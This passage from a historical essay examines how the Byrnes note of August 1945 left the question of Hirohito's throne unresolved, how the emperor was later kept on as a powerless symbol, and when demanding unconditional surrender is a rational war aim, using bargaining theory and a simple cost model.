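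The Allies could have gone further and dropped the demand altogether. Hoover suggested in the spring of 1945 that Japan might keep part of its empire, including Korea. An offer like that, with no occupation and the army intact, might well have interested Anami before August, but it would have left millions of Koreans under Japanese rule. No one in Truman's cabinet was prepared to accept that, and the evidence from Tokyo cannot show that they should have been.

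### What each month cost

Most people who died in the last months of the war were neither Japanese nor American. In *Downfall* (1999), Frank estimated that an average of 100,000 to 200,000 people died in China each month from July 1937 to August 1945, the vast majority of them civilians. He put the monthly average for the rest of Asia in the tens of thousands, and thought it was higher in 1945 because of famine in Vietnam. Robert Newman, in *Truman and the Hiroshima Cult* (1995), suggested that more than 250,000 people would have died each month the war continued after July.

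These figures are rough. Frank's range for China comes from dividing estimates of total deaths, about 10 to 20 million, by 97 months, and nobody counted the dead at the time. An average over eight years may not fit the summer of 1945. The Vietnamese famine was at its worst that spring, and people kept dying from it after Japan surrendered. Deaths also continued in China, where civil war soon followed.

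In Japan itself, Hasegawa writes, American incendiary raids killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima. The two atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. A longer war might have brought worse, because on 11 August the American air command made railways its first priority for bombing. Frank calculates that cutting the railways would have left about half the population in regions that could not feed themselves. Even with peace and American help, official rations in Tokyo provided about 800 calories a day in May 1946.

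At 100,000 to 250,000 deaths a month, the war killed roughly 3,000 to 8,000 people a day across Asia. A four-day delay over the emperor's prerogatives would then have meant between 13,000 and 33,000 deaths. If a better declaration on 26 July could have ended the war before 6 August, it would also have spared Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Grew told Truman that nothing could be lost by trying. That was too confident in June, since a concession might have stiffened the resolve of the men it was meant to persuade. There was much less to lose by the last week of July, with the bombs nearly ready and the invasion more than three months away.

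## How did the emperor keep his throne after an unconditional surrender?

Hirohito remained emperor until he died in January 1989, 43 years after Japan surrendered, although no Allied government had promised that he could keep his throne. Between 10 and 14 August 1945, the Japanese government asked the United States to guarantee his powers and got an answer that neither gave the guarantee nor plainly refused it. The Americans announced only in the middle of 1946 that they would not put him on trial, after they had drafted a constitution that took away his powers.

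### What Tokyo asked for

In the palace bomb shelter, after midnight on 10 August, Foreign Minister Togo wanted to reserve only the emperor's position under Japanese law. Hiranuma Kiichiro, the nationalist president of the Privy Council, objected that the emperor's authority was older than any law and came from the gods. He wanted Japan to accept the Potsdam Declaration on the understanding that it contained no demand prejudicing the emperor's "prerogatives" as a sovereign ruler. Nobody argued with Hiranuma. *Racing the Enemy* (Hasegawa, 2005) suggests that Togo was already struggling to hold out for a single condition and saw no point in quarrelling over its wording.

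The wording of Hiranuma's condition mattered a great deal because, taken literally, it would have preserved the constitutional arrangement under which the army had escaped civilian control. The constitution of 1889 made the emperor "sacred and inviolable" and the source of all legislative, executive and judicial power, and he commanded the armed forces independently of the cabinet. In the 1930s a law professor, Minobe Tatsukichi, tried to define him as an organ of the state with limited powers, but nationalists drove that theory out of public life.

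Historians disagree about how much of this Hirohito wanted. Herbert Bix thinks he shared Hiranuma's view. Hasegawa thinks he cared mainly about the imperial house, and cites his later explanation that an enemy landing near Ise Bay would have put the shrines there and the sacred regalia out of his reach. Hirohito may simply have been willing to try the largest demand on the Allies first. At three in the morning, Anami used the condition to get Suzuki and Yonai to pledge that they would support continuing the war if the Allies refused to recognise the emperor's prerogatives.

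Togo told the Soviet ambassador later that day that Japan's concern was to keep the imperial house, which was much less than the text required. Matsumoto Shunichi, his vice minister, feared that the army would reverse the decision, so he and an editor at the Domei news agency sent the offer abroad in Morse code. They got it past the military censors three times before the censors noticed. On the same day, junior officers gave the newspapers a proclamation in Anami's name, which he had not approved, urging soldiers to fight on even if they had to "eat grass, chew dirt, and sleep in the field". Tokyo's morning papers printed the proclamation on 11 August, along with a government announcement that mentioned preserving the *kokutai*, the national polity, but not the government's acceptance of the Allied terms.

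### The argument in the White House

American monitors picked up the Domei message at about 7:30 a.m. Washington time on 10 August. Truman called Stimson, Byrnes, Leahy and Navy Secretary James Forrestal to a meeting at nine. He asked them whether the message counted as an acceptance, and whether they could let the emperor stay and still get rid of Japanese militarism.

Leahy thought the question of the emperor was minor compared with delaying victory. Stimson said the United States would have needed Hirohito even if the Japanese had never raised the subject, because their armies scattered across Asia would obey nobody else. Using him would save the Americans from "a score of bloody Iwo Jimas and Okinawas". Stimson also wanted to stop the bombing while the two sides exchanged notes, and Forrestal agreed.

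Byrnes opposed accepting. At Potsdam, he said, the Allies had demanded unconditional surrender before the bomb was ready and before the Soviet Union had entered the war, and he could not see why they should now settle for less. He warned that accepting would lead to "the crucifixion of the President". Truman had reason to take the warning seriously. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that the president had received 170 telegrams about the peace rumours, 153 of them from people who wanted hard terms.

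There were also reasons besides politics for refusing. According to Joseph Ballantine, a State Department specialist on Japan, Byrnes had at first leaned towards accepting. Ballantine, his colleague Eugene Dooman and Joseph Grew went to him that morning to talk him out of it, because the emperor's prerogatives "include everything". These were the officials who had worked hardest that summer for a promise about the throne. Hasegawa finds their account credible, and it is persuasive at least in showing that men who wanted Japan to keep a monarchy still thought Hiranuma's version was unacceptable.

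Forrestal solved the problem by suggesting that the reply sound willing to accept but define the surrender so that the Allies still got everything they wanted from Potsdam. Truman told Byrnes to draft it. At a cabinet meeting that afternoon, Truman also said that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing, according to Wallace's diary, which Burr cites.

The first draft of the reply, included in State Department records, would have required the emperor himself and the Japanese High Command to sign the surrender. This followed older policy, under which State Department officials wanted him to "sign and seal" the document and had considered removing him from Japan. Ballantine and Dooman objected, and Byrnes overruled them. John McCloy wanted the reply to state clearly that Japan could keep a monarchy, but Stimson thought Byrnes's draft was good enough.

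Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, and his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, thought it unwise to make the emperor sign the surrender in person. They got that requirement dropped, so he would only have to authorise others to sign. Chiang Kai-shek had preferred the original requirement, but the Americans ignored him. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State* reports that in Moscow, Molotov agreed to the reply but wanted the Allies to settle together who would command in Japan. The Soviets approved the text overnight after Harriman pressed them hard.

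### What Byrnes wrote

Byrnes sent his reply through the Swiss legation on the morning of 11 August. The text, printed in ibiblio's *Surrender of Japan*, quotes the Japanese condition and then sets out the Allied position. From the moment of surrender, the authority of the emperor and the government would be "subject to the Supreme Commander of the Allied powers". The emperor would authorise the signing and order all his forces to lay down their arms. Japan would move its prisoners to safety. The "ultimate form of government" would be established by "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people". Allied forces would stay until they had achieved the aims of the Potsdam Declaration.

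The Japanese could draw some comfort from this. The emperor would have to issue orders after the surrender, so he would remain emperor for some time, and the Allies were not proposing to abolish the monarchy themselves. But Byrnes did not grant the condition. Tokyo had asked for an "explicit indication" that its understanding was correct, and he answered by placing the emperor under a foreign general, which took away the prerogatives that Hiranuma meant.

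Byrnes did not say whether the Allies would try Hirohito, force him to abdicate or leave him alone. He also did not say what would happen after the surrender but before the Japanese people expressed their will, or how the Allies would judge whether they had expressed it freely. Nor did he explicitly reject the Japanese offer.

### Tokyo, 12 to 15 August

Japanese radio monitors heard the reply soon after midnight on 12 August, and officials began arguing about how to translate "subject to". Foreign Ministry translators chose a phrase meaning roughly that the emperor's authority would be under restriction. Army officers made their own translation, in which he became a subordinate. The chiefs of staff, Umezu and Toyoda, told the emperor that acceptance would "desecrate the emperor's dignity" and make Japan virtually a "slave nation", according to the diary of Admiral Takagi Sokichi, which Burr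 published in translation. The emperor replied that they were jumping to conclusions.

Hiranuma also objected to letting the people choose the form of government, since in his view the throne did not depend on their choice. Suzuki briefly favored asking the Allies for clarification, but Togo and Kido talked him out of it. That afternoon Hirohito met the princes of his family. In an account he dictated to aides in 1946, Hirohito recalled that Prince Asaka asked whether he would continue the war if the *kokutai* could not be preserved, and that he answered "of course". In 1946 he was explaining himself to posterity, and perhaps to the Americans too, but the answer did not flatter him, which is a reason to believe it.

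The cabinet argued through 13 August without reaching a decision. Anami said that Japan still had some power to fight. Suzuki now thought the terms gave a "dim hope in the dark" of saving the emperor, and announced that he would ask Hirohito to decide again.

Nobody in Washington could be sure that the Japanese would answer. American codebreakers were reading messages from Japanese army commanders who preferred destruction to surrender. On the 13th General John Hull, a senior war planner, discussed with an officer from the atomic project whether to save further atomic bombs for the invasion beaches. The Americans also resumed the conventional bombing they had suspended, and on the 14th more than 800 heavy bombers attacked Japan.

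Byrnes had meanwhile made the negotiation public. In a letter of 11 August, included in *America at war! (1941-1945)*, he asked the War Department to drop leaflets over Japan, because the Japanese government had not told its people about its offer to surrender and short-wave radio could not reach most of them. Bombers dropped the texts of both notes over Tokyo, and on the morning of 14 August someone brought Kido a copy. He was horrified at what soldiers might do when they read about the offer, and he hurried to the emperor. The two men immediately called the ministers and military chiefs to the shelter, before the army could organise against them.

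The conference began at 10:50. Umezu, Toyoda and Anami again argued against acceptance. Hirohito said he understood the worry about the *kokutai* but believed the Allied reply was well meant, and that continuing the war would reduce the nation "to ashes". The cabinet then agreed unanimously. Its agreement was necessary because, according to a history the U.S. Naval Institute published in 1955, the emperor's opinion had no legal force until his ministers adopted it.

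That night a group of army officers murdered the commander of the Imperial Guards division, forged an order in his name, and occupied the palace grounds. They were looking for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech, which palace staff had hidden. The officers believed that the monarchy mattered more than the reigning emperor, that traitors were advising him, and that disobeying him for a time was more loyal to his ancestors than obeying him, so they did not consider their actions treason. The revolt was badly organised, lacked the support of Anami, Umezu and Toyoda, and collapsed by morning. Anami had known of the plotting and let it continue longer than he should have, but he signed the surrender decree with the rest of the cabinet and killed himself at dawn.

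On 14 August Japan accepted the Potsdam terms in a note that didn't mention the emperor's prerogatives. Truman read it to reporters that evening and told them, "In the reply there is no qualification." At noon the next day the emperor told the Japanese over the radio that he had been able to "safeguard and maintain the structure of the Imperial State". This was the official English for having preserved the *kokutai*, and neither government contradicted the other's account.

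### Was there a contract?

The legal question was whether Japan had gained any contractual rights by accepting the terms. State Department staff had thought in July that it would, although the department wanted a surrender with no contract in it, as the first section described. In the same memorandum, they guessed that the emperor might accept the terms, stay in office, dismiss his militarist advisers, make the constitution democratic and hold an election. They also thought it possible that the existing government would have to retire at once and leave the Allies to rule.

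The lawyers of the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee took the emperor's own surrender out of the draft papers, along with a line in which he would have declared that he was "relinquishing all my powers and authority". In the instrument that Japan signed on 2 September, excerpted by ibiblio, the signatories promised on behalf of the emperor and his successors to carry out the Potsdam Declaration "in good faith", and they repeated the sentence placing his authority under the Supreme Commander. The instrument looks like one half of a contract, because it bound Japan to the declaration but committed the Allies to nothing about the throne.

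Four days later the State Department's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945) ruled out the other half by denying that any contract existed. MacArthur wanted the Japanese to know this and, according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*, got approval to publish the text, which came out on 24 September.

The Japanese critic Eto Jun disputed the American ruling in the late 1970s, arguing that only the armed forces had surrendered unconditionally and that the state had surrendered on terms. Even the Truman Library Institute's *WWII 80* (2025) describes the Potsdam Declaration as a way to avoid unconditional surrender, the opposite of what Truman told reporters. Eto's reading fits the July text of the declaration better than the American one does. But it would not have protected Hirohito, since the declaration does not mention the emperor and the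 Byrnes note placed him under Allied orders. The Allies could have tried him without breaking a term of either document.

### The emperor as an instrument

The Americans relied on Hirohito's authority before they had decided what to do with him. A participant quoted in the Truman Library Institute's *WWII 80 Japan Surrenders* recalled that McCloy doubted whether Japanese troops scattered across Asia would surrender without a direct order from the emperor. McCloy told the participant to draft one. The draft was one sentence long, and the Japanese asked only to change "I" to "We".

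Hirohito issued a separate message to his forces on 17 August and sent princes of the imperial family to Manchuria, China and Southeast Asia to make sure that commanders obeyed. Some commanders had protested against surrendering while their armies were unbeaten, but they gave in. The roughly three million Japanese servicemen overseas laid down their arms with little trouble, apart from the fighting with Soviet forces, which went on into September in places. American troops landed near Tokyo on 28 August without resistance. Stimson's prediction had come true, which gave the occupation a practical reason to keep the emperor, much as the Allies had kept the king of Italy.

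American voters felt differently. In a June 1945 Gallup poll, 33 percent wanted to execute Hirohito, 17 percent wanted a court to decide his fate, 11 percent wanted him imprisoned for life and 9 percent wanted him exiled. Only 7 percent chose a milder answer. WW2 Days counts that 7 percent as wanting him to keep his throne, but nearly half of them wanted to use him as a puppet. In September, Senator Richard Russell of Georgia introduced a resolution to make trying Hirohito American policy.

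Official policy left Hirohito's future open. Under the occupation policy printed by the National Library of New Zealand, the Supreme Commander was "not committed to support the Emperor" and was to use the existing government without supporting it. Orders of November 1945 barred MacArthur from removing Hirohito without consulting the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the end of that month, the Joint Chiefs asked him to collect evidence on whether Hirohito should stand trial.

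MacArthur had probably made up his mind already. He had received the emperor at the American embassy on 27 September, and a few days later his military secretary, General Bonner Fellers, advised him that a trial would be a breach of faith, since the Japanese had understood unconditional surrender to mean they could keep the emperor. On 25 January 1946 MacArthur cabled his answer to Eisenhower, by then army chief of staff. He reported finding no specific evidence connecting Hirohito with Japan's political decisions over the past decade. He warned that an indictment would cause a tremendous convulsion, and that Japan's administration might break down and guerrilla war might follow. He thought it quite possible that he would need "a minimum of a million troops" for an indefinite number of years, and several hundred thousand imported civil servants.

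It would be unwise to treat the million as an estimate, because MacArthur gave no calculation for it. It was also several times the size of the American force in Japan, which was shrinking every week as men went home. His claim about the evidence is even weaker, because his staff had not looked very hard. In March, Fellers told Admiral Yonai that it would be convenient if the Japanese defendants showed that the emperor was blameless, and suggested that General Tojo Hideki, the prime minister who had started the war with the United States, should bear the responsibility. There was a real risk of unrest, as the revolt of 14 August had shown on a small scale. Nobody tested how large the risk was, because the cable largely ended discussion in Washington.

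Other Allies were less easily persuaded. Australia had put Hirohito on its list of suspected war criminals. On 3 April 1946 the Far Eastern Commission, the eleven-nation body that set occupation policy, agreed to exempt him from indictment unless the governments later directed otherwise. On 18 June Joseph Keenan, the American chief prosecutor at the Tokyo tribunal, announced that Hirohito would not be tried. At the end of 1947 Tojo testified that no Japanese would act against the emperor's will, which implied that Hirohito had willed the war. Intermediaries went to see Tojo, and he corrected himself within a week. Two of the tribunal's judges, the Australian president William Webb and the Frenchman Henri Bernard, noted in 1948 that the leading figure had not been put on trial.

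### A symbol without powers

MacArthur protected Hirohito while his staff stripped the emperor's office of its powers. On 1 January 1946 Hirohito issued a statement denying that he was a living god. A month later the Japanese government's plan for a revised constitution, which left imperial sovereignty almost untouched, leaked to a newspaper. MacArthur told his Government Section to write a different constitution, and about two dozen Americans did so in roughly a week.

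General Courtney Whitney, who headed the section, handed the draft to Japanese ministers on 13 February. He told them that MacArthur was determined to protect the emperor from growing pressure abroad for a trial but was not omnipotent, and that accepting the draft would make the emperor practically unassailable. The ministers accepted the draft as the basis for a new constitution. Whitney had in effect offered the kind of bargain that Byrnes had avoided in August, and this time the Japanese gave up the emperor's prerogatives in return.

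Under Article 1 of the constitution, which took effect on 3 May 1947, the emperor is "the symbol of the State and of the unity of the People", and his position derives from the will of the people, who hold sovereign power. Article 4 denies him any powers related to government. He kept ceremonial duties, such as opening the Diet, Japan's parliament, but hardly anything that Hiranuma had tried to reserve for him.

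It is harder to say whether the Japanese people had freely chosen this. They elected a new Diet in April 1946, with women voting for the first time, and its lower house passed the constitution by 421 votes to 8 after months of debate. But Americans had written the draft, occupation censors kept that out of the press, and there was no referendum. Kanamori Tokujiro, the minister in charge of the bill, assured the Diet that the *kokutai* had not changed, because it had always meant the people's devotion to the emperor rather than his legal powers. Hiranuma had insisted on nearly the opposite in August 1945.

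### Concession, refusal or convenient vagueness

Truman said in an interview years later that the Japanese had been told "through regular channels" that Hirohito would keep his throne and would not stand trial. If so, the Byrnes note was a disguised concession. A message to that effect would prove it, but Hasegawa states that Washington never sent one. The best support for Truman's version is his own diary entry for 10 August, printed by the Truman Library (1945): "we'd tell 'em how to keep him, but we'd make the terms". This suggests he expected the emperor to stay. But the same entry mentions a telephone call "later in the week", so he wrote at least part of it after the event, which slightly weakens it as evidence. Washington also asked MacArthur in November for evidence against Hirohito, which it would hardly have done if it had secretly settled the matter in August.

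The historian Paul Ham writes that Byrnes meant to dismantle the imperial system and try the emperor. Hasegawa thinks Byrnes was ready to let some form of monarchy survive, as long as Americans made the decision. Either way, Byrnes promised nothing on 11 August.

That favours the view that the Americans really did refuse to promise to keep Hirohito, and decided to keep him later, for other reasons. If so, officials in the autumn of 1945 should have treated his fate as undecided and argued about it in terms of governing Japan, and for the most part they did. MacArthur's cable to Eisenhower fits this view less well. He wrote that the Japanese believed "rightly or wrongly" that the Potsdam terms were meant to keep the emperor, and would see a trial as a betrayal. Although the Americans had avoided making a promise, five months later their own commander was weighing what would happen if the Japanese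 thought they had broken one.

So the vagueness served a purpose. Showing that both sides needed it requires evidence that the drafters knowingly left the text ambiguous, and that a plain answer about the throne would have failed either way. Forrestal's suggestion to sound willing but define the terms strictly is close to proof that the ambiguity was intended. A plain refusal would very likely have failed in Tokyo, given what Hirohito told Prince Asaka and what Suzuki and Yonai had promised Anami. A plain promise would have been hard for Truman to defend at home, where a third of the public wanted Hirohito dead.

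However, the Japanese side did not need the terms to be vague. Burr reports Hasegawa's argument that an explicit offer of a constitutional monarchy would have undercut the military faction and might have ended the war on 11 or 12 August. That may be too hopeful. Hiranuma had spoken against a constitutional monarchy in the shelter, and Anami could have held Suzuki to his pledge just as easily if Byrnes had sent such an offer instead of his note.

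## When is demanding everything the better policy?

Demanding everything is the better policy when the enemy would probably break any settlement and total victory would do less harm than the second war it prevents. Political scientists have studied how this distrust prolongs wars, and simple arithmetic shows how long it can justify fighting on. Several philosophers object that the arithmetic leaves out how a government wins, and that a demand is wrong if it can be enforced only by deliberately killing civilians.

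### Why governments fight when a deal would suit both

War harms both sides, so two governments that could foresee the result should prefer to agree on it without fighting. In his influential 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments fight anyway, and shows that under very broad conditions there is some deal that both sides would prefer to war.

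Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger state has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. The stronger state can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10), and the weaker one 30 (40 minus 10), so both would do better than war with any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70. Political scientists call these divisions the bargaining range. Its width, 20 here, equals the total damage to both sides, so the more destructive the war would be, the wider the range.

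*Rationalist explanations for war* gives essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal. One is private information. Each government knows more than its enemy about its own army and its own will to fight, and it has a motive to exaggerate both. If the stronger state believes its chance of winning is 80 percent, it will insist on at least 70 percent of what is at stake. If the weaker state puts that chance at only 40 percent, it will concede at most 50 percent, so no division is acceptable to both.

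Fighting tends to correct such mistakes. Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) gives the example of 1859, when Austria expected to overrun Piedmont before French help arrived, while France and Piedmont expected to take both Lombardy and Venetia. After a few months Austria gave up Lombardy and kept Venetia. Weisiger argues that wars of this kind can be long or intense but not both, because at least one side soon learns from heavy fighting that it was too optimistic. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) also finds that private information explains prolonged wars poorly.

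The other reason is the commitment problem, which better information does not remove. Two governments may fully agree about who would win a war today. But if one will be much stronger in five years, it can demand more then, and nobody can hold it to a promise not to. Its enemy may therefore prefer to fight now. Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, surprise attacks, and disputes over things, such as strategic ground, that would make their owner stronger in the next dispute.

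Some writers also count stakes that can't be divided as a cause of war, and *The Causes of War*, a set of UC San Diego lecture notes, lists them. Powell argues that these are really commitment problems too. The Americans and Japanese divided even a throne in 1946, when Hirohito kept the title but lost the powers.

### Total victory as a cure for distrust

Total victory solves the commitment problem by leaving the enemy unable to break its word. Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) builds a theory of war termination on this point and tests it on more than twenty cases. Reiter argues that governments raise or lower their demands as they learn from the fighting, but one that deeply distrusts its enemy may ignore bad news and hold out for absolute victory.

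His best example is Britain in May 1940. France was falling, the Soviet Union was on friendly terms with Germany, and the United States was not in the war. In an interview with the website Rorotoko, Dan Reiter explains that Churchill expected Hitler to demand the British navy and colonies as the price of peace, which would have left Britain at his mercy. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, was more willing to explore terms but did not trust Hitler either. According to Weisiger, Halifax compared any likely deal to the Treaty of Amiens, which gave Britain one year of peace in 22 years of war with France.

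Abraham Lincoln faced a similar choice in the summer of 1864, when Northern support for the war was collapsing and he expected to lose the November election. He could have opened talks by giving up the Emancipation Proclamation, which had freed the slaves in Confederate territory. According to Reiter's explanation in Rorotoko, Lincoln refused because he feared that if he backed down on emancipation, the Southern states would break any agreement and demand full independence. He would not trade away the one point on which he thought the peace depended, though he was not demanding surrender without any promises. The capture of Atlanta in September saved his policy and his presidency.

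In Korea, President Truman decided to conquer the North before the fighting had turned in his favour, then gave up that aim after China intervened in the autumn of 1950. His reversal illustrates why distrust alone is not a sufficient explanation, since it would predict far more fights to the finish than there have been. In Weisiger's main count, only 28 of 103 wars between states ended in conquest. Reiter argues that fighting can also convince a government that it will never win, or that winning will require far greater sacrifices than it thought, and that the government then accepts a settlement it does not trust.

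Weisiger asks why some leaders conclude that no deal with the enemy could ever hold. Britain's leaders in 1940 thought the problem was Hitler's character, which a treaty could not change. Fear of a rising power doesn't fully explain their view, since they expected time to favour their own side. Weisiger counts a demand for unconditional surrender as sincere if a government stood by it when losses were heavy and victory was uncertain. Only four wars between states since 1816 meet that test: Brazil's against Paraguay in the 1860s, the Allies' wars against Germany and against Japan, and Iran's against Iraq in the 1980s.

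He thinks these demands grew out of a misunderstanding. A state attacks because it fears a neighbour will grow stronger and turn on it. If the neighbour never had such plans, it takes the stated fear for a pretext and decides the attacker simply likes war. Paraguay is the clearest example. Argentina did want to annex it, understood why Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, had attacked, and was willing to talk. Brazil apparently did not understand, and it fought until its soldiers killed López in 1870. By some estimates, the war killed as many as two-thirds of Paraguay's people.

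A leader can be wrong about an enemy's plans and still be right not to trust him. Roosevelt believed that Hitler meant to attack the Americas through Brazil, but historians have found no credible evidence of such a plan. Hitler had, however, broken the Munich agreement within six months of signing it, and he refused serious negotiations with the Soviet Union because he wanted its land. The misunderstanding that Weisiger describes explains the form the Allies' distrust took, but it does not show that a settlement with Hitler would have lasted.

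The diagnosis also determined which Germans the Allies could have dealt with. Roosevelt came to blame German society as a whole, so a coup would have changed little for him. Churchill blamed Hitler, the Nazis and Prussia. Weisiger reports that Churchill thought ruling out negotiations with a Germany controlled by its army would go too far.

Iran had driven the Iraqis off its territory by 1982, but it insisted on the removal of Saddam Hussein, and its foreign minister compared the policy to the Allied one in the Second World War. Six years later Iran gave up this demand and accepted a ceasefire that restored the prewar border and left Saddam in power. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, compared accepting it to "drinking a chalice of poison". Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 suggests the Iranians had some reason to think him aggressive, but they were wrong to think they could remove him.

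Weisiger's statistics support part of this argument. He measured how far the balance of power between the two sides had shifted in the years before each war, as a rough sign of how much one of them feared decline. He then compared wars that followed small and large shifts, holding other factors such as terrain at typical values.

| Prediction | After a small shift | After a large shift |
|---|---|---|
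| Median length | Under two months | About half a year |
| Share lasting over a year | About 6 percent | More than a third |
| Share killing more than 100,000 soldiers | Well under 1 percent | About 10 percent |
| Chance of ending in conquest | Just over 5 percent | More than 50 percent |

These differences are large, but they concern shifts in power before a war, not demands made during it. Four sincere demands are too few to test statistically, as he acknowledges. The link between power shifts and destructive wars is also not statistically significant at the usual threshold unless he controls for other factors. The line between conquest and settlement is uncertain too, since he counts Japan's surrender as a conquest in his main version and, because of the emperor, as a settlement in a stricter one.

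### How long is the demand worth holding?

A government that distrusts its enemy still has to ask what total victory is worth. Suppose a settlement now leaves a probability *r* of a second war, which would bring losses of *L*. Insisting on unconditional surrender instead means *m* more months of fighting, with losses of *c* a month. The demand succeeds with probability *q*, and success rules out the second war. If it fails, the government gets the settlement it could have had at the start, with the same risk of a second war.

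Settling now costs *rL* on average. Insisting costs *mc* for the fighting, plus (1 − *q*)*rL* for the chance that the demand fails and the risk remains. Insisting is cheaper only if

*mc* < *qrL*.

If *L* = 100, *r* = 0.2, *c* = 2 and *q* = 0.7, the expected loss from a second war is 20. The demand has a 70 percent chance of removing that loss, so it is worth 14. Fighting on loses 2 a month, so the demand is worth at most seven months of fighting. If the government expects to win in six months it should insist, and if it expects to need eight it should settle. The next table changes one number at a time.

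| Change | Value of the demand (*qrL*) | Limit in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 7 |
| Second war twice as likely (*r* = 0.4) | 28 | 14 |
| Second war half as likely (*r* = 0.1) | 7 | 3.5 |
| Second war twice as costly (*L* = 200) | 28 | 14 |
| Demand more likely to succeed (*q* = 0.9) | 18 | 9 |
| Demand half as likely to succeed (*q* = 0.35) | 7 | 3.5 |
| Each month twice as costly (*c* = 4) | 14 | 3.5 |

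If any of these estimates is off by a factor of two, so is the limit. Estimating *r* is the hardest because it means guessing how another government would behave under terms that nobody has signed.

It is sometimes easier to start with the expected length of the war and work out how likely a settlement must be to fail before insisting makes sense. Suppose a government expects two more years of fighting, a little less than Germany held out after Casablanca. Those years would count as 48 in this example, so the government should insist only if it puts *r*, the chance that a settlement would fail, above two in three. This helps explain why governments that fight long wars for total victory tend to believe that the enemy is aggressive by nature, since hardly any other belief makes *r* so high.

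Even if a second war were certain (*r* = 1), the limit would be 35 months, so certainty doesn't justify an absolute termination condition. The limit disappears only if the government treats *L* as infinite, as Churchill more or less did in 1940, when he thought a bad peace would end Britain's independence. That was defensible then, but a government should be very slow to reason this way, because with an infinite *L* even the smallest chance of a second war justifies a war of any length.

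The rule also makes some assumptions that favor demanding everything. It assumes that a failed demand leaves the government no worse off than if it had settled at the start. If the later settlement would be worse by 10, the limit falls from seven months to five and a half. It also assumes that victory brings no further burdens. If having to occupy the enemy's country would reduce the value of victory by 10, the limit falls to three and a half.

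Reiter's warnings in the Rorotoko interview fit these terms. Total victory over an army can bring on a costly insurgency, as it did in Iraq and Afghanistan. Deterrence held back the Soviet Union for decades, so a government can sometimes reduce *r* without fighting. The threat may also be smaller than it looks, as he says of Iraq in 2003, which turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction.

Announcing the demand can also change the numbers. If the announcement makes the enemy fight two months longer, the government has to count those months in *m*. Weisiger points out that American critics such as Hull accepted the complete defeat of Germany as an aim but objected to saying so in public. But a public demand may also keep a coalition together. If it persuades an ally to stay in the war, and *q* therefore stays at 0.7 instead of falling to 0.5, the limit rises by two months.

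A government also has to recalculate as the war goes on. Suppose it insisted on unconditional surrender because it expected to win in six months, at a cost of 12. After six months it has not won, and its staff forecasts five more months, at a further cost of 10. If the other numbers have not changed, it should still insist, because the demand is worth 14 and the remaining cost is only 10. The total cost will be 22, which is more than the demand is worth, but stopping would not recover the 12 already spent.

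That reasoning is correct, but a government that follows it can fight for years while always expecting to win in five months. To guard against this, the government should revise *q* as well as *m*, because six months of failure are evidence about the chance of success. If *q* has dropped to 0.4, the limit is four months and the government should settle.

Success in the war also makes a settlement safer, because an enemy that has lost its fleet and its oil is less able to start a second war, so *r* falls. But the remaining fight may also be short and nearly certain to succeed. With one month to go, *q* at 0.95 and *r* down to 0.1, the government would give up 2 to gain 9.5. So the case for demanding unconditional surrender may be weakest in the middle of a war, when the enemy has lost much of its strength but can still hold out for a long time.

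### What a beaten enemy can still sell

The rule compares total victory with a settlement that leaves the enemy able to fight again. Paul Kecskemeti, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, described a third possibility in *Strategic Surrender* (1958). A government that has lost the war can still inflict losses on the victor in a last battle. According to Military Wiki's summary of the argument, surrender spares the loser a final rout and gives the victor what he wanted without those losses. Because both sides gain, the loser has something to bargain with even when he cannot win.

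On the same numbers, a victor who insists on unconditional surrender with three months of war left can expect to lose 12, of which 6 comes from the fighting and 6 from the 30 percent chance that the demand fails. Suppose the enemy offers to disarm and accept occupation at once in return for one concession. The victor should agree if granting it would lose him less than 12 and wouldn't bring back the danger of a second war. These conditions may well allow the enemy to keep its king, but they rule out leaving its army intact.

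This is a strong objection to the view that unconditional surrender rules out bargaining, because a victor can sometimes gain total control by conceding less than it would lose by fighting for it. The Allies did something like this with Italy and came close to it with Japan.

There are two difficulties. One is that a loser who knows he can trade his last resistance for concessions will try to get more for it, as Anami tried to do with his plan for Kyushu. The other is a commitment problem in reverse. Once the loser has handed over his weapons, he can't make the victor keep the bargain, so he has to trust a government that has publicly refused to promise him anything.

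After Kecskemeti's book appeared, Senator Stuart Symington accused RAND of defeatism for studying how the United States might surrender, and Congress banned spending public money on such work. According to Military Wiki, Symington had apparently misread the study, in which Kecskemeti looked at cases where America's enemies had surrendered and asked whether earlier, negotiated surrenders would have served American interests better.

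### Aims that outlive their reasons

Governments often fail to redo this calculation. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later became a senior Pentagon official, tried to explain why in *Every War Must End* (1971). He observed that military staffs plan campaigns in great detail but give little thought to how the fighting will stop. Japan's leaders prepared the attack on Pearl Harbor carefully but had only a vague idea of how to end the war it began.

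In Iklé's account, once a war is under way, people come to defend its aims for reasons other than the original ones. Leaders who promised a great victory will lose office, or worse, if they accept less. Each month's deaths make a modest peace harder to justify to bereaved families. Officials who suggest terms risk a charge of treason, and Iklé noticed that English has no equally harsh word for people who ruin their country by fighting too long.

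Some well-known wars fit this pattern. Tuck, in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars*, lists three that continued long after the prospect of victory had faded. Germany could no longer win by mid-1944 but fought until May 1945. In Korea, neither side had a chance of clear victory after the first year, but the war lasted three. In Afghanistan, the coalition's efforts had begun to fail by 2006, but major American combat operations continued until 2014. Iklé's explanation is not the only one for these cases. Reiter would point to distrust in Korea, and Hitler had his own reasons for refusing to stop.

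An alliance can also tie a government to aims it would not have chosen alone. *How do wars end*, a May 2026 report from IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, traces this in both world wars. In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. By March 1915 Britain had accepted Russia's claim to Istanbul and the straits, though it had spent much of the previous century trying to keep Russia from taking them. The report describes the Casablanca demand as a similar attempt to keep Russia in the alliance.

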